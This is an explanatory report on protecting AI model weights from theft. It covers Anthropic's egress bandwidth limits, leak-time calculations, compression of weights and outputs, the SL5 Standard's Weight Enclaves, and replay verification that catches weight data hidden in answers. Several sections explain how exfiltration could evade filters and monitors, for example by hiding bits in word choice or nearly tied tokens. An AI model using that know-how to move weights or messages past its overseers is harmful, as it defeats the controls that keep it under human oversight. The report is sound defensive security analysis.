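A developer that accepted the risk of browse-up could at least restrict it to text. A window of 24 lines of 80 characters, updated once a second, shows at most 1,920 bytes per second. A thief recording one researcher's window for eight hours a day would need about 50 years to collect a terabyte, or about six months if recording a hundred researchers' windows. A megabyte of training code would take about nine minutes to collect from one window.

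## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

A cap on outbound traffic works even if nobody can tell what the traffic contains, so it is useful for the material that guards handle worst, such as free text written by a model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced outbound limits in May 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already discussed such limits in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), though he expected that the basic idea was already well known.

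### What Anthropic announced in 2025

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic adds protections as its models become more dangerous (Anthropic, 2023). It calls the tiers of protection AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are unrelated to RAND's security levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

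Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new security measures, which include more than 100 controls. Many are standard practice at other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic calls its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" experimental. These restrict egress (outbound traffic) from the computing environments that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to either copy them slowly or cause a visible jump in traffic, which security systems can then block.

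Anthropic didn't claim its first limits were tight enough to stop a theft. It expected to reach a point where removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems. The work had already helped by forcing its engineers to find out what data was leaving and how. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thought it might eventually need.

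ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and state campaigns that don't specifically target Anthropic. It excludes states that do target the company and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in the same month as the release. It had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company therefore didn't present its bandwidth limits as a defense against the attackers that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop.

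### What it has reported since

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed outbound bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The next report, in August, also included the limits among ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. Targeted attacks by states remained out of scope, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company has never published the size of its bandwidth cap.

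A bandwidth cap also protects only the site where it applies. Anthropic sells access to Claude both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a thief would prefer the copy with the loosest limit. In 2025 Anthropic required such cloud partners to have equivalent security. It gave nine examples, from audit logs to penetration tests, but didn't include outbound limits. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

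Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April and took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, which complements a bandwidth cap's limit on how much can leave. A thief then has to use a connection that Anthropic permits, such as the one that carries answers to customers.

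Anthropic has also been testing full isolation. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype, begun in the spring, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, to measure how much such security would reduce productivity. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years and moved staff to more ordinary security work. But in the October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said it would soon deploy inference systems, which run finished models for users, in isolated environments. The prototype had run test workloads without matching physical security, and the update did not include a figure for the lost productivity.

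An isolated inference system still has to send out answers, so the company will need to decide how much text to let through.

### How to calculate the time to leak

The time a thief needs depends on four quantities:

*days to leak* = *W* / (*B* × *s* × *f*)

- *W* is the effective weight size, the fewest bytes from which the thief could restore a useful copy of the model.
- *B* is the number of bytes that can leave per day.
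- *s* is the share of that traffic the thief controls.
- *f* is the fraction of the controlled bytes that can carry hidden data.

In the worst case, the thief controls all the traffic and can fill every byte with weights, so *s* and *f* both equal 1. The developer would then have to cap traffic at about 5.5 gigabytes per day (2,000 gigabytes divided by 365) for a two-terabyte model to take a year to leak. That is about 0.5 megabits per second, enough for four music streams at ordinary MP3 quality.

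A large developer's customers need far more outbound bandwidth. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handled about a trillion tokens per day in November 2025. If a tenth of those were output, and OpenAI's models generated four times as much output as OpenRouter handled, they generated about 400 billion tokens per day. Each token ID takes about two bytes, so this output came to about 0.8 terabytes per day. Both assumptions are rough, and traffic has probably grown since.

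A cap of one terabyte per day would let the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples leak in one day, and a two-terabyte model in two. The 5.5-gigabyte cap would make theft much slower but would block more than 99 percent of the answers. A closed research cluster can have a much lower cap because it serves no customers.

The daily terabyte covers all of OpenAI's models and sites. If a developer split that traffic among ten sites and capped each at 100 gigabytes a day, a thief with access to one site would need ten days to steal a one-terabyte model. With access to all ten, the thief could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one day.

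The worst case may be too pessimistic if the thief has to hide the weights in ordinary answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated the other quantities for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and a size of 3.6 terabytes. They assumed 100 million daily users, of whom 0.2 percent were fake accounts belonging to the thief. Each user received ten pages of text per day, for a total of three terabytes. About a tenth of the bits in a text can carry hidden data, so the thief would collect

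3 TB × 0.002 × 0.1 = 600 megabytes per day

and need 6,000 days, or about 16 years, for the whole model.

The time falls quickly if the service also sends images, sound or video, because these take up far more bytes. The table uses the same assumptions, and its last column shows the time if the thief could first shrink the model to 1/32 of its size.

| What each user receives per day | Total sent per day | Full model | Model at 1/32 of its size |
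|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 3 TB | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 153 TB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 3 PB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 116 PB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A developer could avoid the larger totals by keeping the language model on its own servers and turning its text into speech or video elsewhere. The cap on data leaving the servers that hold the weights would then only need to allow for text. Brown and colleagues suggest this kind of separation, but it wouldn't work for a single model that produces the images or sound itself.

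They also assume that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. A 16-year theft would then succeed about 0.25 percent of the time, and a 188-day theft about 83 percent. With a daily chance of 1 percent, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of detection. It would probably rise with the amount of data the thief took, but their calculation doesn't include this effect.

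### How small the weights can get

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately and at full speed. A thief can accept a copy that needs more training before it works well. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a stolen copy can be as a result.

Brown and colleagues got their best result from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, normally stored at 16 bits each. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they call sixteenfold compression, although the ratio is closer to fourteen. They retrained it on a billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of its original training text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed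 file. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the model scored 48.4 percent.

The score of the larger Qwen2-7B fell further, from 70.5 percent to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per parameter and 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits. But it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress. They found that the 70 billion parameters of Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold compression. They didn't fully test whether the compressed model still worked, so compression on that scale is a possible risk that they haven't demonstrated.

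Even the tested result greatly shortens the time a cap protects a model. Suppose the two-terabyte model has a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. At 1.15 bits, it takes up 144 gigabytes, and the cap meant to last a year lasts 26 days. To restore the full year, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 0.4 gigabytes per day, or 36 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 56k dial-up modem. At RAND's allowance of 50 gigabytes per month, sending out the whole model would take about three months instead of 40.

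The reduction is smaller if the developer already stores the weights at 4 bits, as DeepSeek does for most of its latest model. A two-terabyte file would then hold four trillion parameters and shrink to 575 gigabytes, which would take about three and a half months to leak under the original cap. It is also unclear how well a frontier model would recover. A multiple-choice exam may not reveal damage to harder skills, such as working on a program for several hours. A careful developer would still base its cap on the size of the smallest plausible copy of the weights, rather than the size of the file it uses.

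Making the weights harder to compress helps only slightly. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model and made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would stretch a 26-day theft by one to three days. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records the time and the data center. The mark survived further training, though they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. It could help a developer trace a stolen model, but only after the theft.

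### Compressing text before it leaves

A developer can also lower the cap by compressing the answers. The proposal from Redwood Research uses a weak model that the developer wouldn't mind losing, with one copy inside the boundary and one outside. The strong model writes an answer inside. The inside copy of the weak model predicts each token of the answer from the ones before it, and software sends out only the information needed to correct the predictions. The outside copy makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and recovers the exact text.

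The method is called arithmetic coding. If the weak model gave a token probability *p*, the token takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit, one with 90 percent takes 0.15 bits, and one with 0.1 percent takes about ten bits.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works on real chatbot conversations. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to compress the text to 18 percent of its size, counting each token as about two bytes. The common compression program gzip only reduced it to 77 percent by the same measure. The team then trained small add-ons for Mistral on ten topics, such as programming and fiction. With the right add-on, the text shrank to 9 percent. When software chose the add-on from the user's prompt alone, the text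 shrank to 10 percent, even though the software chose correctly only 55 percent of the time.

Text compressed to 9 percent of its original size takes about 1.4 bits per token. The measured saving is large, but well short of the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt guessed in 2024 might be possible. A developer that sends out one terabyte of text per day could lower its daily cap to 100 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model would then take ten days to leak instead of one.

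The main drawback is the computing required. A terabyte per day at two bytes per token is about 5.8 million tokens per second, and the outside copy of the weak model has to process every one. If one chip could decode 10,000 tokens per second, decoding would take about 580 chips, plus more inside for encoding.

The two copies must also make exactly the same predictions. Different chips, or even different groupings of requests on the same chip, can change the last digits of a calculation. Rinberg and colleagues warn that one mismatch can corrupt all the text decoded after it, because each prediction depends on the text decoded so far.

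The data sent along with the tokens can cancel much of the saving from compression. Users expect an answer to appear as the model writes it, so tokens have to be sent a few at a time. Ten compressed tokens take up only 14 bits, but the addressing information on an internet packet usually takes up at least 320. Greenblatt suggested sending ten tokens from each of 128 answers together, so that each packet would contain about 1,800 bits of tokens. The developer would also have to add the usual 200 bytes of labels per token outside the boundary, because the labels for 500 billion tokens would take up 100 terabytes.

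The saving can be larger if the user doesn't need the exact words. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, solve competition math problems and then rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. The rewritten answers compressed to 3.9 percent of the original size, compared with 7.3 percent without rewriting. Choosing the shortest of ten rewrites brought this down to 3.4 percent and changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the researchers didn't check whether the short answers were still clear, which would matter to someone trying to learn from them.

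Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the boundary, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them from inside, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave, because a second copy of Haiku inside can produce the same questions. A typical Opus solution to one of the competition problems is about 18,000 bits long, so ten bits is about 0.06 percent of it. On other tests the figure was as high as 0.37 percent.

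The answers are much worse. With Opus answering its questions, Haiku corrected 23 percent of the school mathematics problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still corrected 19 percent, so most of the improvement came from reconsidering the problem. On programming tasks the figures were 38 and 36 percent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone, with 11 percent against 7. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't with a real customer. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

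The table applies these ratios to a terabyte of text per day. The last column assumes that the one-terabyte model has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so a copy at 1.15 bits per parameter takes up 72 gigabytes.

| Treatment of outgoing text | Size after treatment | Cap needed per day | 1 TB leaks in | 72 GB leaks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 10 hours |
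| Mistral-7B with add-ons | 10% | 100 GB | 10 days | 17 hours |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.9% | 39 GB | 26 days | 1.8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.37% | 0.6 to 3.7 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years | 19 to 120 days |

Exact compression shrinks the developer's answers by about a factor of ten, while compression can reduce the weights a thief must send by a factor of 14, though the ratios are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of text. A developer that compresses its answers but ignores how far the weights can be compressed would be slightly worse off than the simple one-day estimate suggests.

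Rinberg and colleagues propose using the yes-or-no method only for the most capable model, with a weaker model writing the answers that users see. This makes sense if weaker models are much less dangerous to lose. If the weaker model also needs strong protection, it needs its own tight cap.

Some data can stay inside the cluster without affecting the answer. Redwood Research points out that this includes prompts, drafts the model discards, and reasoning the user never sees. For a model that thinks at length before a short reply, keeping the reasoning inside could save more bandwidth than compression does. The developer would lose that saving if customers wanted to read the reasoning.

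### Would anyone notice?

A thief who used the entire cap for a day would leave no bandwidth for answers to customers, who would complain within minutes. On this view, the one-day estimate is far too pessimistic, because no thief could control all the traffic for that long.

The objection holds for a cap with no spare capacity, but a developer can't run a service that way because demand varies during the day and the cap has to fit the busiest hours. If peak demand is twice the average, a service that sends one terabyte per day needs a cap of two terabytes per day. A thief could then take the unused terabyte each day without delaying any answers. Customers wouldn't notice, so the developer would have to rely on its own monitoring to detect the extra traffic during quiet hours.

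A thief who stays within normal traffic has a harder time. Greenblatt argues that the thief would struggle to create huge numbers of fake requests for long, or to hide much data in real answers without making them noticeably worse. If the thief could use 1 percent of a terabyte per day, stealing the full one-terabyte model would take 100 days, and stealing the 72-gigabyte copy would take about a week. Replaying a sample of requests on a trusted server could reduce the usable fraction further.

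The cap also determines how quickly the developer has to react. Suppose an alarm goes off as soon as a thief starts using all the bandwidth, and staff need two hours to cut the connection. Under a cap of one terabyte per day, the thief would have 83 gigabytes by then, more than the whole compressed model. Under a cap of 5.5 gigabytes per day, the thief would have less than half a gigabyte. An automatic cutoff could act within seconds, but a false alarm would interrupt service for every customer.

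All of this assumes that the thief can't raise the cap. A software limit may fail if an attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. Redwood Research therefore suggests outbound cables that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate, with several independent devices counting the traffic. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

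## Weight Enclaves in the SL5 Standard

An outbound cap disrupts a company less if most of its work doesn't require sending data through the capped connection. The SL5 Standard, the source of the rules on code signing and data screening described earlier, therefore divides an AI company's network into an outer network and inner networks called Weight Enclaves. Researchers work and run most of their experiments on the outer network. The protected models are in the enclaves, and the cap limits what can pass from an enclave to the outer network.

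The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, runs the task force behind the standard. The task force has about 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data centers and national security, according to the institute's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard, from May 2026, covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is an overlay, a set of additions to the US government's general catalog of security controls, NIST SP 800-53.

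### One network inside another

The outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, each protected by at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Every site must be a Red Zone, a soundproofed and radio-shielded space that follows the US government's rules for intelligence facilities. Windows are generally forbidden, as are wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

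Each Weight Enclave is in a single facility within this network. It holds the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including those used for training, answering prompts and interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations). The server racks need their own shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another.

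The enclaves have a managed connection that carries signed code in and results out, so they aren't strictly air-gapped, although Thiergart and colleagues call them that. The air gap is around the outer network. A thief would therefore have to get the weights through the cap and then carry them across the gap.

The cap matters because many people work on the outer network and one of them could be a spy. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading AI company work with weights in their daily research. Under the standard, most of them could reach the weights only through signed programs. An employee who smuggled out a drive could take only what the cap had already let through. The cap doesn't protect the company's training code, though, because researchers write that code on the outer network.

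### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether extra training on corrected programs makes the company's best model write code with fewer security flaws. They leave their phone outside and enter a Red Zone office through a pair of interlocking doors.

The first difficulty may be getting researchers permission to work at their own desks. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may be in a Red Zone without an escort. That level is meant for custodians of the weights, but the whole outer network is in Red Zones, so the rule as written covers every researcher's desk. A company with 1,000 researchers would have to clear nearly all of them to the highest level or continuously escort those it didn't clear.

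At their desk, the researcher writes one program that trains the model and another that gives it 500 programming tasks and counts the flaws. They can try both immediately on a less capable model, because the outer network allows unreviewed code in confined environments. This test run should catch most ordinary mistakes.

The programs are then tested and signed. Each company decides which actions need two people's approval, and for operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian. The signed programs enter the enclave, where the AI chips check the signatures before running anything.

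The 500 transcripts of the model's work could take up a gigabyte. The standard doesn't set a rate for the cap, but at RAND's allowance of 50 gigabytes per month, sending them out would take over 14 hours, even if nobody else used the link. The program therefore counts the flaws while inside the enclave and sends out a table of a few kilobytes, which takes less than a second. If three of the results look odd, the researcher can request those transcripts and receive them in about five minutes.

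A crash is more troublesome, for example if the program runs out of memory because the protected model is larger than the one used in the rehearsal. The researcher can't open a session in the enclave to investigate, because the standard bans interactive coding there. They have to read the error report, correct the program and submit it for approval again. If each run takes ten minutes and each approval two hours, they can make three attempts in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 without the approval step.

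### What has to fit through the cap

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it holds even if nobody detects an attack. They state that the cap assumes protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where this is false, a company needs "alternative controls".

The assumption holds easily for routine results. The curves, scores, transcripts and bug reports in the ledger came to about 220 megabytes per month, less than 1/4,000 the size of a one-terabyte model. The assumption also holds for coding help. If 1,000 researchers each received 100,000 tokens from the protected model every working day, about 8 gigabytes would pass through the cap each month.

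To save bandwidth, the standard suggests putting systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and having programs there combine results before sending them out. Like Redwood Research, it also suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside. But researchers checking whether a model is deceiving them need to read that reasoning. A signed monitoring program inside the enclave could read all of it and send out only the suspicious passages.

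The most ambitious suggestion is for AI systems that do research themselves. The strongest model writes a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model on the outer network writes the code and runs it. A plan of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes. Writing and debugging the code might take 500,000 tokens, or 2 megabytes, so sending only the plan cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Ten thousand copies of the strongest model, each writing a million tokens of code per day, would send out 40 gigabytes a day, compared with 80 megabytes if they sent only plans for the same work.

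Many other experiments can also stay outside the enclave. Researchers can try new training methods on small models, prepare data and develop tests without the protected weights. But small experiments don't always predict what happens in a large run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that techniques chosen in small tests are often suboptimal at full scale, and that some coding errors appear only at that scale.

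### Changing the code during a run

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, changes its training code often. Over three months, its engineers interrupted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. Wan and colleagues also followed two runs on 9,600 chips, one lasting three months with 20 such updates and the other lasting one month with 31. Each update stopped training for only about a minute. Improved code raised the chips' useful output to 1.25 times its starting level in the longer run and 1.58 times in the shorter one.

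Waiting for a signature would delay these gains, but the chips could keep running the old code in the meantime. If every update had arrived a day late, the one-month run would have finished about nine hours later and the three-month run about five hours later. If every update had arrived a week late, the one-month run would have finished about two and a half days later and the three-month run about one and a half days later.

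These estimates assume that engineers can work on the next update while the last one awaits approval. If they need to see how each change performs before designing the next, 31 one-day waits would use up the whole month.

Urgent repairs are more expensive. If a fault stops 9,600 chips that each cost $2 per hour, a day's wait costs about $460,000. A company would want testers on call at night. It could also return to an older version of the code that is already signed.

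Most failures don't need new code. ByteDance's system resolved 300 incidents in the two runs, 249 of them by replacing machines, restarting or going back to earlier code. A company could have such a system tested and signed before the run begins. Harder faults would take longer to find in an enclave, because engineers would have to wait for approval of any diagnostic tool that wasn't already signed. Even without that wait, engineers at ByteDance once spent over an hour and a half diagnosing a communication failure by hand, and needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a chip that made silent errors.

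The company's platform ran 778,135 training jobs in those three months, or over 8,000 per day. People couldn't review new code for each one. Under the standard, most such jobs would have to use less sensitive models on the outer network, or run the same signed program with different settings.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research can reverse the standard's assumption about size, because researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. If each layer produces 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, a four-byte token of text produces 10,000 bytes of activations per layer.

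*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes tools that break these activations down into more recognizable features. Making the tools required storing about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations from models with at most 27 billion parameters. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data. The largest model in that project takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the data was two million times larger than the model. Under RAND's allowance, the data would take about 180,000 years to leave an enclave.

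The standard therefore puts interpretability work inside the enclave, where the data can stay. A summary, such as the ten passages that most strongly activate a certain feature, can leave and might take up 4 kilobytes.

The ban on interactive coding is probably a bigger problem than the cap. Interpretability researchers often type a line of code, look at a chart and decide what to try next. A company could sign a tool that runs a fixed range of analyses and lets the researcher choose the feature and the text, but a new kind of analysis would have to wait for new code. Researchers could explore on a smaller model outside the enclave and then send in a finished program. They might miss something, since Google DeepMind notes that some behaviors appear only in larger models.

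### Sandboxes and the web

Reinforcement learning fits the design worst. A model in training writes and runs millions of unreviewed programs in sandboxes. The standard allows only tested and signed code in an enclave, and only systems that need direct access to the weights. The sandboxes meet neither condition, so they go on the outer network.

Every command the model writes would then count against the cap. By the earlier estimate for a platform of DeepSeek's size, that comes to 60 gigabytes per day, or 1.8 terabytes per month. A cap loose enough for this output would let an entire one-terabyte model leak in 17 days. Even if the commands were compressed tenfold, they would still use more than three times RAND's allowance. For systems that use this much data, the standard advises moving them into the enclave, but that conflicts with its ban on unsigned code.

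A company could try putting the sandboxes in a separate isolated zone beside the enclave. Commands would pass into that zone over a fast link, and test results would return to the enclave. A second, much tighter cap would limit traffic between the zone and the outer network. Weights that leaked into the sandboxes would be stuck behind the second cap, if the zone had the same physical protection as the enclave.

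Agents that need the live web can't work on either network. Agents there can use a stored copy of websites, which the company brings in through its staging area. An employee at an ordinary office computer could look up something recent and submit the page for screening, but this can't replace a million searches a day.

Applied to the ledger, the standard has these effects:

| Work | Where it happens | What crosses the cap | Effect |
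|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | Enclave | Loss curves, under 1 MB each | Continues |
| Adding training data | Staging area, then enclave | Nothing | Waits for screening |
| Experiments on less capable models | Outer network | Nothing | Continues |
| Scoring the protected model | Enclave | A few KB at most | Continues |
| Reading its transcripts | Outer network | Up to 2 MB each | Continues in small numbers |
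| Coding help from the protected model | Outer network | 8 GB a month for 1,000 people | Continues |
| Changing code during a run | Outer network, then enclave | Nothing | Slows by hours or days |
| Debugging | Enclave, with signed tools | Error reports of a few KB | Slows |
| Interpretability | Enclave, with signed tools | Summaries of a few KB | Slows, perhaps severely |
| Reinforcement learning in sandboxes | Depends on the rule applied | 1.8 TB a month if outside the enclave | Needs another design |
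| Working from home | Nowhere | Nothing | Stops |
| Live web searches | Nowhere | Nothing | Stops, except on stored copies |

### Objections from practitioners

*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that many people underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Its author agrees that the results leaving an isolated network needn't be large, but expects most of the delay to come from researchers waiting for approval of experiments and tools, seeing fewer of other teams' results and having less access to the newest models. Safety research could suffer most, because much of it consists of experimenting on the most capable model available. The author still calls the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology could do extreme harm.

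According to the essay, researchers are likely to lose most direct use of the newest models in their work. The standard avoids part of this loss by letting a protected model design experiments and run them in confined environments on the outer network. But a safety experiment that retrains the protected model has to run in the enclave, with signed code and the delays that signing involves.

A year before the standard's publication, its lead author raised similar concerns in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers wouldn't move to the desert to be near a data center. The standard addresses this by allowing distant offices on the outer network. Thiergart also asked whether companies could keep serving their models at SL5. The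 standard doesn't settle this question. It forbids outside connections and publicly accessible systems, so a customer's prompt has no network route to an enclave.

Companies can avoid some of the disruption by preparing. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, recommends recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a local replacement for each. Wikipedia, for example, can be downloaded. The post also suggests trying secure ways of working with weights while engineers can still fall back on their usual methods and complain about what doesn't work. The task force's target of three to six months depends on such preparation. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops tended to think that reaching SL5 would take more than six months and a great deal of government help.

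Anthropic's isolated prototype could provide better evidence about the cost if the company publishes its measurements. The company has also inventoried the controls it needs and started implementing them, according to the October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

### The missing bandwidth limit

Thiergart and colleagues list the size of the cap among their open questions. They say only that the cap should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" and leave companies to decide what is acceptable. Two companies could therefore set caps that differ by a factor of a hundred and both claim to comply.

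The choice of cap would strongly affect researchers. If 1,000 people shared RAND's 50 gigabytes per month, each could transfer out about 2.4 megabytes per working day, roughly one long transcript. A cap a hundred times higher would allow each person over a hundred transcripts per day, but a thief who used all the bandwidth could steal a one-terabyte model in six days.

A single cap wouldn't suit every model, and a company can replace a rate limiter fairly late, but it can't easily move a building. The cap determines whether the sandboxes and petabytes of activations need space and power in the same facility as the weights, so a company planning for 2028 has to choose at least a rough figure now. It also has to guess how separate an enclave must be, because the standard doesn't yet specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

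The required chips may not arrive in time either. They have to keep the weights hidden from the ordinary computers that control the chips, and makers must design this in before production. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether the proposed checks on sequences of chip operations are practical for training, inference or interpretability. For now, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. The standard leaves open how much assurance this provides compared with government accreditation.

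## Replaying model answers to find hidden weight data

A cap on outbound data must still let through answers to customers, so a thief who controls the servers that generate them can hide weight data in the wording. Replay verification tests for this by rerunning a logged request on a trusted server and checking that the answer sent was the one the model should have given.

### Why filters for odd text fail

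The crudest way to steal the weights is to send them as long strings of digits, which a filter for unusual patterns would catch. The thief could then swap the digits for ordinary words. A better filter uses a language model to measure how improbable each answer is, because words chosen at random read like gibberish. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a thief can pass this test too by choosing only among words that fit the context.

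When a sentence could continue equally well with "quick" or "fast", a thief can use "quick" for 0 and "fast" for 1, and the answer still reads normally. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that if standard cryptography is secure, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide data in text that the filter flags hardly more often than innocent text. The method may need a great deal of computing.

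### What the seed decides

A defender who knows how the model chose its words can better detect hidden weight data. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Widely used serving software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. These numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence of numbers.

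| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| fast | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| early | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With this seed, the server should send "fast". If it sends "quick" instead, the sentence still reads well, but a trusted server running the same model, prompt and seed will get "fast", and the difference needs an explanation.

The trusted server feeds the prompt and the whole answer through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position at once and is about 3 to 10 times as fast as writing the answer again. If the server wrote its own answer instead, one difference from the original could change everything after it.

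*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested replay on three open models, with about a million tokens for each combination of chips, software and settings. When the model and settings were the same, over 98 percent of tokens matched the replay, and where they differed there were usually only two or three possible tokens. The method also finds ordinary faults. Within 300 tokens, it could detect that the model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits. *DiFR* also mentions a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. A company therefore has reasons to replay answers even if it never expects a theft.

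### Why honest servers differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A model's calculations contain a huge number of such sums. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and chips split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of varying answers. The number and type of chips also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and a small early difference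 can change how a reasoning model thinks from then on.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software adds no random numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. In the company's test, one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times this way and produced 80 different answers.

Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. It might shift a total by 0.001, which can't overturn the 0.5 lead that "fast" has in the table. If the two best totals were 2.801 and 2.800, either word could come from an honest server. A thief who wants every token to pass the check can therefore hide data only in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

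This gives a limit on hidden data that doesn't depend on how clever the thief is. If the verifier would accept *A*₁ different tokens at the first position, *A*₂ at the second and so on, an answer of *n* tokens can hide at most

log₂ *A*₁ + log₂ *A*₂ + … + log₂ *A*ₙ bits.

A position with only one acceptable token can hide no data, because the logarithm of one is zero. A 500-token answer can hide ten bits if two tokens are nearly tied at ten positions and only one token is acceptable at the rest. Without any check, a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could send 17.2 bits per token, or about 8,600 bits in the same answer.

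### Servers, logs and trust

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume that the thief fully controls the inference server, which holds the weights and writes the answers. A separate server stands between it and the customers and logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and code. An isolated verification server replays a random sample from the log, and the security team looks into large discrepancies. The design depends on several assumptions:

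- The verification server runs its code correctly and isn't itself a way out for the weights.
- The log records every answer exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it afterward.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the verifier will replay.
- The seeds come from a trusted source, and the inference server can't retry until it gets a useful one.
- No other outbound path exists, including the timing of answers.

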